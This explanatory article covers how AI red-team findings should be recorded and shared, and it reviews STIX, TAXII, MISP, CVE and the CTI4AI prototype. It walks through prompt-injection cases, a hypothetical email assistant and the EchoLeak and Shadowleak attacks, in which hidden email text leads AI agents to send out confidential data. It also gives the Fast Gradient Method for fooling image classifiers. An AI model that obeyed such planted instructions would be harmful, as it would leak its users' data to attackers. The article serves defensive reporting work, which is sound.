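# Sharing AI red-team findings: what a structured vulnerability and threat report should contain

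## What does an AI red team find, and who needs to know?

An AI red team is a group of people or a set of automated tools that finds out how an AI system fails by attacking it with permission. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the attack taxonomy of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, similarly defines red teaming as structured testing, often with adversarial methods, for flaws and vulnerabilities. These include unforeseen behaviour and risks from misuse.

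*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) traces the term "red team" to a tabletop war game that the Prussian army adopted in 1812, in which blue pieces stood for Prussia and red ones for the enemy. The US National Security Agency brought red teaming into computer security in the 1980s. AI companies took it up in earnest after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, and less than a year later the hacker conference DEF CON hosted the largest AI red-teaming exercise until then.

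Red teams may be employees of the company that built the model, contractors, or independent researchers, whose permission to test is less certain. In *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, Longpre and Appel point out that a company's terms of service may forbid reverse engineering or automatic data collection. They want companies to promise not to take legal action against researchers who follow published rules. Much of the testing can now be automated. In a common set-up, one language model writes attack prompts, another is the target, and a third judges whether the attack worked. In *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies*, Srivastava, Janardhan and Jauhari (2026) argue that manual testing is too slow and expensive for frequent use, though human oversight remains necessary.

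Red teaming achieves little unless someone acts on the findings, and acting on them starts with a report. Majumdar and colleagues want organisations to track each problem, rank it by risk, fix it and then check that the fix has not caused a new one. Without this process, they write, red teaming is "merely a performative exercise".

### The basic terms, on one case

Suppose an email assistant can read an employee's inbox, search company files and send messages. An outsider sends the employee an email with an instruction hidden in the text. When the employee later asks the assistant to summarize the inbox, it follows the hidden instruction and sends confidential files to the outsider.

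| Term | Meaning | In the email case |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Flaw | Conditions or behaviour that let a system violate a safety, security or other policy | The assistant treats text in incoming mail as instructions, although company policy lets only the employee direct it |
| Vulnerability | A flaw that an attacker could exploit | Anyone who can email the employee can steer the assistant |
| Hazard | Conditions that may lead to an incident, with or without an attacker | A harmless newsletter with the line "forward this to your team" could set off the same behaviour |
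| Finding | One failure that a red team has produced and documented | The red team sends a test message to a test mailbox, sees a dummy file leave, and records what it did |
| Incident | A real event in which harm, loss or a policy violation has occurred | A real employee's files reach a stranger |

"Flaw" is the broadest of these words. The definitions largely follow *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), which introduces an open-source form for reporting AI flaws. Only "hazard" and "vulnerability" are hard to tell apart. *FLARE-AI* defines both as "a set of conditions that may lead to an incident" and notes only that safety engineers tend to use "hazard" and security professionals "vulnerability". The form separates them more clearly by treating a flaw as a vulnerability if someone with bad intent could use it. Reporters answer early on whether that is possible and whether harm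 has already happened, and their answers determine which questions come next.

*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes a real version of the email case, called EchoLeak. The security firm Aim Security discovered it in Microsoft 365 Copilot, and it is now listed in CVE, the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities. An outsider's email could lead the assistant to retrieve company data from beyond that email and encode it into a web request that the attacker could observe. Microsoft fixed the problem and reported no known exploitation against customers. EchoLeak was therefore a vulnerability, and the researchers' demonstration resembles a finding, but by Microsoft's account no incident followed.

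"Threat" and "risk" are often confused with these terms. Srivastava and colleagues use "threat" for any potential source of harm, such as the outsider who writes the email. "Risk" combines the likelihood that the threat succeeds with how bad the result would be.

### The main kinds of finding

Most findings fall under one or more of these headings:

- Evasion: an attacker alters an input so that a model misreads it, as when small changes to an image make a vision system take a stop sign for a speed-limit sign.
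- Poisoning: an attacker plants or changes training data so that the finished model misbehaves.
- Extraction: an attacker's queries draw out private information, such as details of the model's design or passages from its training data.
- Jailbreak: a user words a request so that the model produces output that its developer has tried to block.
- Prompt injection: untrusted text enters the model's input and overrides the instructions of the application's designer.
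- Unsafe agent action: an agent, meaning a model that can act through software tools, takes a harmful step such as deleting a file or sending it to the wrong person.
- Ordinary software bug: the fault lies in the conventional code around the model, for example an access check that fails and exposes another customer's chats.

The headings overlap. The email case is a prompt injection by method and an unsafe agent action by result, so a form that allows only one "type" would omit one or the other.

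Prompt injection also comes in two forms that call for different defences. Vassilev and colleagues explain that in direct injection, the attacker is the user who types the prompt. In indirect injection, a third party plants text in something the system will read later, such as a web page, document or email, and the user is often the victim. Both work because a language model receives instructions and data through the same channel. Vassilev and colleagues compare this with SQL injection, in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command.

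Poisoning training data does not require breaking into a laboratory. Publishers of large training sets sometimes distribute a list of web addresses instead of the content, and an attacker may be able to buy some of the listed domains and change the content there.

Including ordinary bugs in the same report is optional. Vassilev and colleagues leave conventional attacks on AI platforms to existing cybersecurity taxonomies. *CTI4AI* (Nguyen, Morgan and Mittal, 2022), an early prototype for sharing red-team findings, lists exploitation of traditional software flaws alongside evasion, poisoning and model replication. The wider scope is better for a shared report, because a red team that tests a whole product cannot know in advance what kind of fault it will find. Some findings involve no attack technique. *Organization Matters* (2025), a study of red teaming for generative AI, counts audits for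 discriminatory performance and checks for harmful output as red teaming.

### White-box and black-box access

A finding also depends on what the attacker knew. In a white-box attack, the attacker has full knowledge of the system, including its architecture and training data. In a black-box attack, the attacker knows little or nothing about the system's internals and typically just sends inputs and reads outputs. In a gray-box attack, the attacker has partial knowledge, such as a model's architecture but not its parameters (the numbers set during training).

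Some attacks need white-box access. In the fast gradient method, which Nguyen and colleagues used in their prototype, the attacker runs an image through the network, calculates the loss (a measure of how wrong the output is), and shifts the pixels in the direction that increases the loss. Calculating that direction requires access to the model's internals. Black-box access can still reveal some of a model's internals. Vassilev and colleagues cite work that used only specially crafted queries to recover the size of a hidden layer, and one layer of weights, from commercial language models.

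Outsiders can sometimes carry out an attack that a report labels "white-box", even though they lack the developer's access to the model. They can work out a prompt on a model whose weights are public, where they do have white-box access, and then use it against a closed model. Vassilev and colleagues describe adversarial text that transferred in this way.

An attacker's knowledge of a model is also separate from what the attacker can control. The outsider in the email case cannot query the assistant and needs no knowledge of the model, only the ability to put text where the assistant will read it. Vassilev and colleagues call this ability resource control, and a report that described the attack only as "black-box" would omit it.

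### What each recipient needs in order to act

The model's developer has to reproduce the failure and fix it. Longpre and colleagues consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations between June and August 2025, and the developers among them stressed that a model's name is not enough. Claude, for example, comes in several families, versions and modes, and people reach it through a website, a programming interface or another company's product. Developers wanted the version, the route of access and the location, which matters for local law. Several also wanted a way to identify the session where the failure occurred. Academic researchers suggested describing both the expected and the observed behaviour. If the report on the email assistant omits the list of tools the assistant could use, the developer may test the same message on a set-up with no access to files, see nothing happen and close the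 case.

A company that only bought the assistant usually cannot change the model, so it mainly needs to know whether it is affected. That means knowing which products and versions have the flaw, which settings and connections make the attack possible, and whether the fix is already in place or requires the company to act. The connections matter as much as the model, because an assistant that can summarise mail but cannot send anything out, by message or by web request, gives this attacker far less to work with.

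That company's security team wants to know whether it could detect the attack. It usually relies on cyber threat intelligence, which *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Krawczyk, Szczepkowski and colleagues, 2026) describes as the collection, analysis and sharing of information about cyber threats. That information covers attackers, their methods, the weaknesses they use and the traces they leave. A trace that software can check for, such as the fingerprint of a malicious file, is called an indicator. Krawczyk and colleagues argue that new types of indicator are needed because many attacks on AI systems do not fit the existing categories.

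An indicator is useful only if the security team checks the log where it appears. In the Shadowleak demonstration, which *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* also covers, hidden text in an email instructed ChatGPT's Deep Research agent to collect sensitive data from the inbox and visit an attacker's web address with the data included in it. The request came from the service's servers, so the user's browser and the company's device monitoring might not have recorded it. The report needs to tell the security team where the traces would appear, and to state plainly if they would appear only in the vendor's records.

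Other developers need to know whether the attack also works on their models. Longpre and Appel note that a flaw in one general-purpose system is often present in similar ones. To check, a developer needs a description of the method that is general enough to try on other models, and a list of the models on which the red team tried it, including those where it failed. Other developers are currently the group least likely to hear about a finding. Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that developers share reports with competitors, so the finder has to notify every affected company separately. According to Longpre and Appel, many finders tell only one developer or nobody.

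Coordinators and researchers compare reports to find patterns. A coordinator, such as the CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University, helps researchers and vendors handle a vulnerability that affects several parties. Coordinators asked Longpre and colleagues for a field that shows whether the finder has already told another agency or company. Security researchers warned that near-identical reports with slightly different prompts could flood a system.

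The AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI-related harms, illustrates the scale of this sorting work. Krawczyk and colleagues cite a March 2026 count of 5,499 reports describing only 1,366 distinct incidents. They also found that contributors fill in the basic facts reliably but are inconsistent with optional labels, such as type of harm or cause of failure. Counts of incidents by cause therefore partly reflect which contributors filled in that field.

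### Why a PDF or a social media post serves them badly

A narrative PDF can describe a red-team exercise very well and still fail most of these readers. The deploying company has to search forty pages for a version number. The coordinator cannot tell whether two documents describe the same attack, because one team writes "jailbreak" where another writes "prompt injection". Language models now make it easier to pull facts out of prose, which somewhat weakens the case for rigid forms. But no tool can extract a fact that the author left out, and authors are more likely to notice an omission when a form has an empty field for it.

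Social media posts are worse. Longpre and colleagues report that many jailbreaks appear there, sometimes irresponsibly. A screenshot of a prompt and its answer shows that a jailbreak worked once, but rarely shows the exact model version, the number of failed attempts or whether the developer knows about it. It can also give attackers a working method before anyone has a fix.

Structured reports also have drawbacks. Red-teamers told Longpre and colleagues that a complicated form with many required fields would discourage reports, and reporters wanted room to describe problems that fit no existing category. Outsiders also lack the knowledge to fill in some fields. Someone who tests a closed model can seldom tell whether its training data or its hidden instructions caused a failure, and would have to guess if the form required an answer.

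Majumdar and colleagues think AI red teaming concentrates too much on individual models. They want red teams to question the whole project, beginning with whether it needs AI at all. The most important result of an exercise may be that nobody has the authority to switch the system off, and a finding like that has no model version or attack prompt for a report to record.

Longpre and colleagues combined a few required fields, others to fill in where they apply, and free text alongside the menus. The hard part of designing any shared format is deciding which facts about a finding need a standard field, so that strangers can search, compare and act on them, and which can stay in the author's own words.

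## What can existing cyber threat-intelligence practice supply?

Computer-security teams agreed years ago on standard fields for describing attacks on ordinary software. Their best-known format is STIX (Structured Threat Information Expression), a language for writing cyber threat intelligence that other people's software can read. The standards body OASIS maintains STIX and TAXII, a protocol for sending this intelligence between organisations. OASIS lists the US cybersecurity agency CISA, IBM, Fujitsu and Trend Micro among those that have confirmed using STIX 2.1. Krawczyk and colleagues consider conventional threat intelligence a solid foundation, though it was not designed for the risks of AI systems.

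### The objects in a STIX file

A STIX file describes a graph whose nodes are objects and whose edges are relationships between them. OASIS's *STIX Version 2.1 Errata 01* (2025), a draft that corrects small errors in the standard, defines two main families of object. Domain objects contain analysts' conclusions or advice. Cyber-observable objects contain facts about things on a computer or network, such as a file, a web address, an email message or a running process, but not who was responsible or why.

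There are 19 types of domain object. A red team would mostly use these seven:

- Attack pattern: a way of attacking, such as spear phishing (sending a carefully written email to get a particular person to click a link).
- Vulnerability: a weakness in a product, usually with a pointer to a public catalogue.
- Indicator: a pattern that security software can search for.
- Observed data: raw observations, with the times at which someone saw them and how often.
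- Course of action: advice on preventing an attack or responding to one.
- Identity: a person, organisation or group, which may be the victim or the source of the information.
- Report: a collection of other objects on one subject, with a description.

The STIX course of action object is unfinished. OASIS has reserved a field for machine-executable instructions, but for now the advice has to be written in prose.

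Most relationships are separate objects, each with a source, a target and a type. For example, a course of action "mitigates" an attack pattern, and an attack pattern "targets" a vulnerability. Users can add their own relationship types. Because relationships are separate, a company can relate two objects that others wrote and state how confident it is in the relationship. Facts about an object itself, such as who created it, go inside the object, and only its creator can assert them.

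A sighting is a special relationship for reporting that someone has seen what an object describes. It can include a count and point to the observed data behind the claim.

### A software attack in three linked objects

OASIS gives an example with Poison Ivy, a trojan (a malicious program that poses as a harmless one). One object describes a suspicious file, another describes the malware, and a relationship connects them. To send all three together, a company can put them in a bundle, which has its own type and identifier and a list of objects. These are the main fields:

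| Object | Field | Value | Meaning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Indicator | `id` | `indicator--8e2e2d2b…` | The object's unique identifier |
| Indicator | `created_by_ref` | `identity--f431f809…` | The organisation that wrote it |
| Indicator | `created`, `modified` | 6 April 2016, 20:03:48 for both | Equal times mark a first version |
| Indicator | `indicator_types` | `malicious-activity` | The kind of activity a match suggests |
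| Indicator | `pattern` | A file with the SHA-256 hash `4bac2739…` | What to search for |
| Indicator | `pattern_type` | `stix` | The language of the pattern |
| Indicator | `valid_from` | 1 January 2016 | The date from which a match counts |
| Relationship | `relationship_type` | `indicates` | The source is evidence of the target |
| Relationship | `source_ref` | The indicator's `id` | Where the link starts |
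| Relationship | `target_ref` | The malware's `id` | Where the link ends |
| Malware | `name` | Poison Ivy | The usual name |
| Malware | `is_family` | `true` | A family of programs, rather than one file |
| Malware | `malware_types` | `trojan` | The kind of malware |

Each object also has a `type` and the version of STIX its creator used. Like the indicator, the relationship and the malware object each have an identifier, a creator and dates.

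A hash is a short value calculated from a file's contents. The recipient's security software calculates the hash of each file it scans and compares it with the one in the indicator. If they match, the analyst follows the relationship and learns that the file belongs to Poison Ivy. Changing a single byte of the file changes its hash, so this indicator will miss even a slightly altered copy.

Putting objects in the same bundle does not imply that they are related. To indicate that they are related, an analyst uses a report object or, for an investigation still in progress, a grouping object.

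### Identifiers, versions and confidence

A STIX identifier combines the object's type with a long number. OASIS recommends a random number for domain objects, so a company can create an identifier without asking a central office. For observable objects, it recommends calculating the number from the object's contents, so two companies that report the same internet address get the same identifier and their recipients can see that the reports overlap.

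To correct an object, its creator sends it again with the same identifier and a later `modified` time, and recipients treat the latest version as current. Only the creator may issue a new version. A company that disagrees with the original can publish its own object under a new identifier and link it to the old one as `derived-from`. Creators should also publish a new object when a change would alter the meaning of the old one, such as attributing an attack to a different country.

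A creator can also permanently revoke an object, which means that the creator no longer considers it valid. OASIS lets recipients decide what to do with revoked data, so one may delete it while another keeps a copy for its records.

The optional `confidence` field runs from 0 to 100 and records how sure the creator is that the information is correct. If the field is missing, the confidence is unspecified, not zero. Other organisations can attach an opinion object that records how far they agree, or a note with further context.

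External references connect an object to records elsewhere. OASIS's spear-phishing example points to entry 163 in CAPEC, a public catalogue of attack patterns. A reference that includes a web address should also include a hash of the linked content, so that readers can check whether the content has changed.

### Incidents and extensions

The incident object is even less complete than the course of action object. Apart from the fields that all domain objects share, it has only a name and a description. OASIS labels it a stub and suggests adding the missing fields through an extension.

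An extension can add fields to an existing type of object or define a new type. It has its own identifier, so recipients can look up what the extra fields mean. OASIS has reserved some obvious field names, for example `severity`, so an AI extension would have to call that field something else. Before extensions existed, people invented custom fields. OASIS's draft *STIX Extension Definition Policy Version 1.0* (2025) advises converting those to extensions, because future versions of STIX may not support custom fields.

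The STIX incident extension shows how slowly an extension can become part of the standard. In OASIS's *STIX Incident Core Extension now Live*, a May 2022 mailing-list notice, a working-group member hoped that the first version would enter the next STIX 2 release. That version put events, impacts and tasks inside the incident object, which proved too limited for complex cases. OASIS's *Incident Extension Suite* (2024), a draft of the second version, makes each of them a separate object. The April 2025 edition of STIX still had only a stub for the incident object.

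The draft is still worth borrowing from. Investigators must state an incident's status, such as suspected or confirmed, and they can give separate scores for how critical it is. An event does not need an attacker, since a user or administrator can cause one by mistake. The draft would therefore cover the harmless newsletter that sets off the email assistant.

### How TAXII and MISP move the information

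TAXII specifies how a client, such as a company's threat-intelligence software, exchanges objects with a server. The current standard is OASIS's *TAXII Version 2.1* (2021). A server has one or more API roots, which are web addresses that each have their own collections. A collection is a store of objects, often for a group whose members trust each other. A group of banks might have one collection for malware and another for fraudulent websites.

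Suppose one of the banks wants to share the Poison Ivy objects. Its client first requests information about the server. In an example from ThreatConnect's commercial product documentation, *TAXII 2.1*, the server returns a title, the TAXII versions it supports and the largest message it accepts. The client then lists the collections and adds the objects to one of them. The server returns a status record, which the client can check later to see which objects the server accepted.

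The other banks' clients regularly poll the server for objects added since their last request. They can filter the request, for instance to receive only indicators, or download a manifest, which lists the available objects and versions without their contents. OASIS's *TAXII 2.1 Interoperability Test Document Version 1.0* includes tests for all these steps and for deleting an object.

The server cannot yet push updates to members. According to OASIS's *Introduction to TAXII*, TAXII 2.1 reserves the terms for channels that would let clients subscribe to updates, but leaves defining those channels to a later version. A correction or revocation therefore reaches each bank only when its client next polls the server, and someone who received the original by email may never see it.

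The main alternative is MISP, an open-source platform with its own data format. Its basic unit is the event, which holds everything about one case. An event contains attributes, each a single piece of data such as a file hash, a domain name or the subject line of an email. The event's author can mark an attribute as suitable for automatic detection. Users can also attach entries from galaxies, which are shared libraries of larger concepts such as known attackers, malware families and attack techniques, to an event or an attribute.

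In MISP, the Poison Ivy case would be one event, with the hash as an attribute and the malware's name taken from a galaxy. This is quicker to write than a set of STIX objects, but it records less about how the pieces are connected. MISP also flags when the same attribute value appears in two events.

In MISP, groups of attributes can follow a template, and communities can write new templates. MISP already has one based on the STIX incident object and its extension. Staff of CIRCL, the Luxembourg computer-emergency centre that leads MISP's development, also help chair and edit STIX. A format for AI findings could start as a MISP template and move to STIX later, as long as its fields have the same meaning in both.

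### CVE and CWE identifiers

CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) gives a number to a specific vulnerability in a product, or in code that several products share. The record contains a short description, the affected products and versions, and at least one public reference. A company can compare these versions with its installed software to see what needs an update. The number also lets vendors, journalists and security teams be sure they mean the same flaw.

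CWE (Common Weakness Enumeration) is a list of types of mistake. CWE-89, for example, is SQL injection. Thousands of CVE records can share one CWE number, because programmers make the same mistake in thousands of products.

A threat report, unlike a vulnerability record, describes who is attacking, how they do it, and what traces they leave. The CVE record for EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot (CVE-2025-32711), identifies the product and the kind of harm. To find out whether anyone used the flaw, a security team also needs to know how the attack works and which logs might show it. STIX can connect the two kinds of information with a vulnerability object that refers to the CVE record and an attack pattern that targets that vulnerability.

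A red-team finding identifies a weakness in a product, like a CVE record, and describes a method and the traces it leaves, like a threat report, but it usually involves no real attacker.

CWE has begun to cover AI. In 2024 it added CWE-1426, for products that do not properly check what a generative model produces, and CWE-1427, for products that build prompts from outside text and let that text act as instructions. In 2025 it added CWE-1434, for unsafe settings for running a model, such as the setting that controls how random its output is. All three describe mistakes in building or configuring a product, so they suit the email assistant better than a model that gives dangerous advice because its safety training was weak.

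CVE has a similar limit, because the programme defines a vulnerability mainly by damage to confidentiality, integrity or availability. The email attack fits this definition because it exposes confidential files, but a jailbreak that produces abusive text causes no such damage in the usual sense, so a red team cannot count on getting a CVE number for it.

The wider catalogue system may also change. In August, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology asked for ideas on modernising its National Vulnerability Database, which adds information to CVE records. In response, *The National Vulnerability Database in an Age of AI*, by Leiserson, Lord and Zabierek, proposes four structural changes to rebuild the CVE ecosystem. Their concern is that AI-driven threats are outpacing organisations' efforts to manage vulnerabilities, which is a separate problem from how to describe a weakness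 in a model.

The AI Vulnerability Database (AVID) is specific to AI, but it is small. Krawczyk and colleagues counted 40 vulnerabilities in it, all from 2022 and 2023, and ten public reports, two of them from 2025. One of the 2025 reports describes a language model that gave a biased rating to a neutral sentence about the country where a film was shot. Nobody attacked the model, and it is hard to see what a CVE record of this problem would contain.

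### Assumptions that often fail for AI systems

CVE records and STIX objects work well for ordinary software partly because of how that software behaves. AI systems often behave differently.

Version numbers are the most obvious problem. Customers who install the same version of an ordinary program normally have the same code, but customers who use the same hosted model may get different behaviour, because the provider can change the model, its hidden instructions or its filters without renaming the product. Ordinary online services have this problem too, but with a language model even a small change to the hidden instructions can decide whether an attack works. Models with public weights are easier to identify, since anyone can check the exact file by its hash.

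A software exploit usually works every time under the same conditions, although some exploits depend on the timing of two processes. Language models often choose their words partly at random, so the same prompt may work in three attempts out of twenty. If that is the true rate, a developer who tries the prompt twice has a 72% chance of seeing nothing wrong. STIX has no standard place to record how often a prompt works. Its observed data includes how many times something was seen but not the number of attempts, so "seen three times" could mean three successes out of three or out of three hundred.

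Patches for models are also less final. A report on ordinary software can often name the version that fixes the flaw, and a customer who installs it can close the case. With a model, further training or a new filter may only make an attack succeed less often, and a reworded prompt may get past it. Some fixes do hold. For example, the email assistant's developer could remove its ability to send messages without approval, which would stop this route to the files whatever the prompt. In STIX, a course of action can "remediate" a vulnerability, meaning clean it up, or only "mitigate" it. Most changes to a model's training belong under "mitigate" until someone has tested them against variations of the attack.

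Exact indicators probably transfer least well to AI findings. Attackers on ordinary systems change their files to avoid detection, which is one reason STIX indicators can have an expiry date. But rewording a prompt takes almost no effort, and a language model can produce thousands of versions. Chang, Saade and colleagues (2025), in *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report*, list 40 techniques and 112 subtechniques but leave out procedures (the specific instructions and tools that attackers use) because they consider them too numerous and too quick to change to be worth cataloguing.

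Some exact indicators remain useful, including the hash of a poisoned model file and the domain to which a hijacked assistant sends data. For a prompt, a description of the behaviour it causes is likely to remain useful longer than its exact wording. For example, the description might say that the assistant reads an email from outside the company and then contacts an unfamiliar website without the user requesting it. To search for that behaviour, a security team needs a log of what the assistant read and which tools it used. None of the 18 types of observable object in STIX describes a prompt or a tool call by an AI agent.

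A CVE number also normally covers a flaw in one product or one piece of shared code. If two companies make the same mistake independently, their products normally get separate numbers. A jailbreak can work on several companies' models even when the models share no code, and separate records would hide that it is one method. STIX handles this better because a single attack pattern can target many vulnerabilities.

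Finally, much of STIX concerns attackers, with objects for threat actors, their campaigns and the sets of intrusions that analysts attribute to one organisation. A red team should leave these out. If it listed itself as a threat actor, a recipient's software might start to treat the team's test servers as hostile.

### What carries over well

The parts of STIX that manage information depend much less on how the affected system behaves than its other parts do. An AI red team could use STIX identifiers unchanged. A report can receive an identifier before anyone agrees on whether the finding is a vulnerability or a safety problem, and before a vendor accepts the report. The team can add a CVE number later as an external reference.

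Typed links would help with the flood of near-identical prompts that security researchers described to Longpre and colleagues. A coordinator can mark one report as `duplicate-of` another and keep both. If a second team adapts the attack to a different model, its attack pattern can link to the first as `derived-from`, so readers can follow the method from model to model. Someone still has to decide whether two prompts use the same method and therefore count as duplicates.

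The rule that only the creator may change an object suits AI findings because other people who test them will often get different results. A developer who cannot reproduce an attack should not be able to rewrite the report, but can attach a dissenting opinion and explain how it ran the test. Readers then see both accounts and who wrote each one.

A report should be revoked if its finding turns out to be wrong, for example because the model that judged the answers counted refusals as successes. If the developer has fixed the flaw, the report is still true of the older system, which someone may still be using, so the fix should be recorded in a new version of the report or in a linked course of action instead.

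The practice of stating confidence also carries over to AI red-team reports. Confidence and success rate need separate fields, because a red team can be 95% sure that an attack works one time in ten.

The malware analysis object is a helpful model for describing a test. It has fields for the analysis tool and its version, the operating system, other installed software and the configuration, so that someone else can repeat the setup. An AI report would replace most of these with fields for the model, its settings and its tools, but would record them for the same reason.

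STIX also suits categories that are still changing. For many fields, OASIS suggests a list of terms but lets authors use others, which recipients may ignore if they do not recognise them. A red team can therefore report a new type of attack before there is a standard term for it. However, two teams may label the same attack differently unless both use a suggested term whenever one fits.

Under the incident draft, if a report does not give the number of people affected, readers should assume that the author is not sharing it. An author who means that nobody was affected has to enter zero. AI reports need the same rule for attempts, affected models and known misuse, because readers can easily mistake an empty field for zero.

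STIX lacks a standard way to describe an AI system and what happened when someone attacked it. An extension could add both and keep the existing identifiers, links and version rules. The 2022 CTI4AI prototype was an attempt to fill the same gap with AITI, its own adaptation of STIX.

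## How did the CTI4AI prototype record a red-team finding?

Nguyen, Morgan and Mittal (2022) described their prototype, which they called a work in progress, in *Poster CTI4AI*, a three-page paper in the proceedings of ACM CCS, a computer-security conference. They wanted to turn the result of an attack on a model into a record that other organisations' software could read.

CTI4AI has three stages. A toolkit attacks the model, an encoder turns the result into an AITI record, and a server passes the record to other organisations. Nguyen and colleagues ran the first stage on one image classifier and printed one example record for the second, but only proposed the third.

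### The attack on the image classifier

Nguyen and colleagues ran the attack with the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART), a Python library available through a programme of DARPA, the US defence research agency. The user supplies a model and a dataset, chooses an attack and sets its parameters. ART wraps the model so that the same attack code works with different machine-learning frameworks, such as PyTorch and TensorFlow.

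The target was a ResNet-50, a popular type of image-recognition network, trained on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour pictures in ten classes, such as frogs and trucks. The attack was the Fast Gradient Method. *Training Machine Learning Models by Regularizing their Explanations* (2018) gives the formula for its usual version, which in slightly simpler notation is:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ L(x, y))

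- x is the original image, as a list of numbers (one for each colour of each pixel), and x′ is the altered image.
- y is the correct label, for example "frog".
- L is the loss, or how wrong the answer is.
- ∇ₓ L is the gradient. For each number in the image, it gives the rate at which the loss would change if that number rose slightly.
- sign keeps only the direction of that change: +1 if the loss would rise, −1 if it would fall.
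- ε (epsilon) is the size of the step.

Suppose the values in the image run from 0 to 1 and ε is 0.2. A value of 0.5 becomes 0.7 if raising it would increase the loss, and 0.3 if lowering it would. The step is the same size whether the value affects the loss a lot or a little. An attacker who wants one particular wrong answer, such as "truck", calculates the loss for that label instead and subtracts the step. Nguyen and colleagues seem to have wanted any wrong answer.

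The model correctly classified 90.74% of the unaltered images, but only 44.41% of those altered with ε at 0.2. The attack therefore made at least 51% of the model's correct answers wrong. The share could be higher, because a few wrong answers may have become right.

This is a real failure, but the evidence for it is limited. Nguyen and colleagues tested one model at one value of ε and do not say how many images they used. They also do not report a comparison with random noise of the same size. If the pixel values ran from 0 to 1, each could change by a fifth of the full range, and random noise that strong might also reduce the model's accuracy somewhat.

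Even the strength of the attack is uncertain, because Nguyen and colleagues do not state the norm for ε, the rule for measuring the size of a change. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) classifies the usual version as an L∞ attack, which limits the largest change to any single value. ART also lets the user choose the L2 norm, which limits the combined change to the whole image. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so under an L2 limit of 0.2 a typical value would change by less than one of the 255 steps between black and full brightness. Readers can judge the strength only from a few sample images.

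### The objects in AITI

The encoder writes its output in AITI, which reuses much of STIX. Nguyen and colleagues list several inherited domain objects, including course of action, identity, indicator, observed data, threat actor, report and vulnerability. AITI also keeps STIX's relationship and sighting objects. A red team should use sightings carefully, because a recipient could mistake one from a laboratory test for evidence that criminals are using the attack.

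Nguyen and colleagues then add five objects. The last column below applies each one to the ResNet-50 test.

| Object | Meaning | Example values in the paper | For the ResNet-50 test |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI attack | The type of attack | Evasion, poisoning, model replication, exploiting traditional software flaws | Evasion |
| AI attack pattern | The way attackers try to compromise a model | No examples | Fast Gradient Method |
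| Affected user personas | The types of user the threat can affect | Average user, security researchers, AI/ML researchers | Unclear, since the paper mentions no users |
| AI paradigms under threat | How developers built the model and how it runs | Cloud, public servers, edge (on or near the user's device) | None clearly fits |
| AI use cases | What people use the system for | Security-sensitive, non-security-sensitive | Depends on the product |

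The "paradigms" object has the most practical value of the five, because where a model runs affects what an attacker can do to it. An attacker may be able to copy a model from a phone and run the Fast Gradient Method on it directly. With a cloud model, the attacker would usually have to prepare the images on another model and hope they transfer. The definition of "paradigms" covers both where a model runs and how it was built, but the example values cover only where it runs.

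The "use cases" object is too coarse to distinguish the email assistant that forwards confidential files from a malware detector or an airport face scanner, since all three are presumably security-sensitive.

AI attacks also probably don't need their own attack pattern object. STIX already has an attack pattern object, and security software that searches for it would miss anything stored under a new type. Many attacks would also be hard to assign to one type or the other. The attack on the email assistant begins with an ordinary deceptive email and becomes an AI attack only when the assistant reads it. Adding fields to the existing object would avoid this choice.

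None of the five objects describes the model or the test, which is the most serious omission. A red team could put the hash of a model file in a standard STIX file object, but Nguyen and colleagues do not discuss this. AITI predates ChatGPT, and its list of attack types does not include prompt injection.

### The published record, line by line

The example record for the ResNet-50 test has four descriptive fields. The first, `description`, states in one sentence that a Fast Gradient Method attack is possible against a ResNet-50 object-recognition model trained on CIFAR-10.

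The sentence is true, but it would be true of nearly any image classifier whose developers had not specifically defended it. "ResNet-50 trained on CIFAR-10" could also refer to any of many models with different weights, some of them trained to resist exactly this kind of attack. Someone who owns one of these models and receives the record would still have to run the attack to find out whether it works on their copy.

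The other three fields and their values are `sophistication` (`easy`), `resource_level` (`individual`) and `primary_motivation` (`personal-gain`). In STIX, all three belong to the threat actor object and describe an attacker's skill, available resources and main reason for attacking. This case involved three university researchers with a National Science Foundation grant and no attacker.

`easy` is an odd value for a person's skill. The terms that STIX suggests for this field run from `none` to `strategic`, and although it allows others, `easy` more naturally describes the attack. As a description of the attack, it is useful but incomplete. The attack takes a few lines of Python with ART and a copy of the model but is considerably harder without the copy, and none of the four fields records that the test was white-box.

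`individual` has a similar problem. One person could plausibly carry out this attack alone, and a recipient would want to know that. But the field then records the resources an attack requires, while a STIX user would expect it to record the resources a known attacker has.

The motivation value `personal-gain` does not suit a laboratory finding. In STIX it refers to money, and there is no obvious way to profit from making a network mistake a small picture of a frog for a truck. At best, the value is a guess about a future attacker of another system. It could also mislead an analyst, whose search for financially motivated attacks would return a university experiment. A red team should leave motivation out until someone has used the attack and there is evidence of why.

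Much of what the researchers knew about their own test is missing from these four fields:

| Fact | In the paper | In the four fields |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Attack method | Fast Gradient Method | Yes, in prose |
| Architecture and training data | ResNet-50 and CIFAR-10 | Yes, in prose |
| Epsilon | 0.2 | No |
| Accuracy | 90.74% before, 44.41% after | No |
| Attacker's access | White-box | No |
| Attack software | ART with PyTorch, without version numbers | No |
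| Exact model file | No hash or download address | No |
| Norm and number of images | Missing | No |

The most serious loss is the two accuracy figures, the experiment's only measurements. Without them, a recipient cannot tell whether the model fails on half its images or only a few.

The omissions are frustrating because software could have filled most of these fields. Epsilon and the norm are settings in ART, so the encoder could copy them. It could also count the images, look up each library's version and hash the model file. A long form may put reporters off, but they spend no time on fields that the testing tool completes. Connecting the attack tool to the encoder is the best idea in CTI4AI, though the example makes little use of it. A person would still have to add information the tool lacks, such as which products contain the model and who could be hurt.

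### Sharing the record

Nguyen and colleagues propose adapting a server like TAXII or the MISP platform for the third stage. They consider AITI compatible with existing TAXII services but report no exchange between two organisations.

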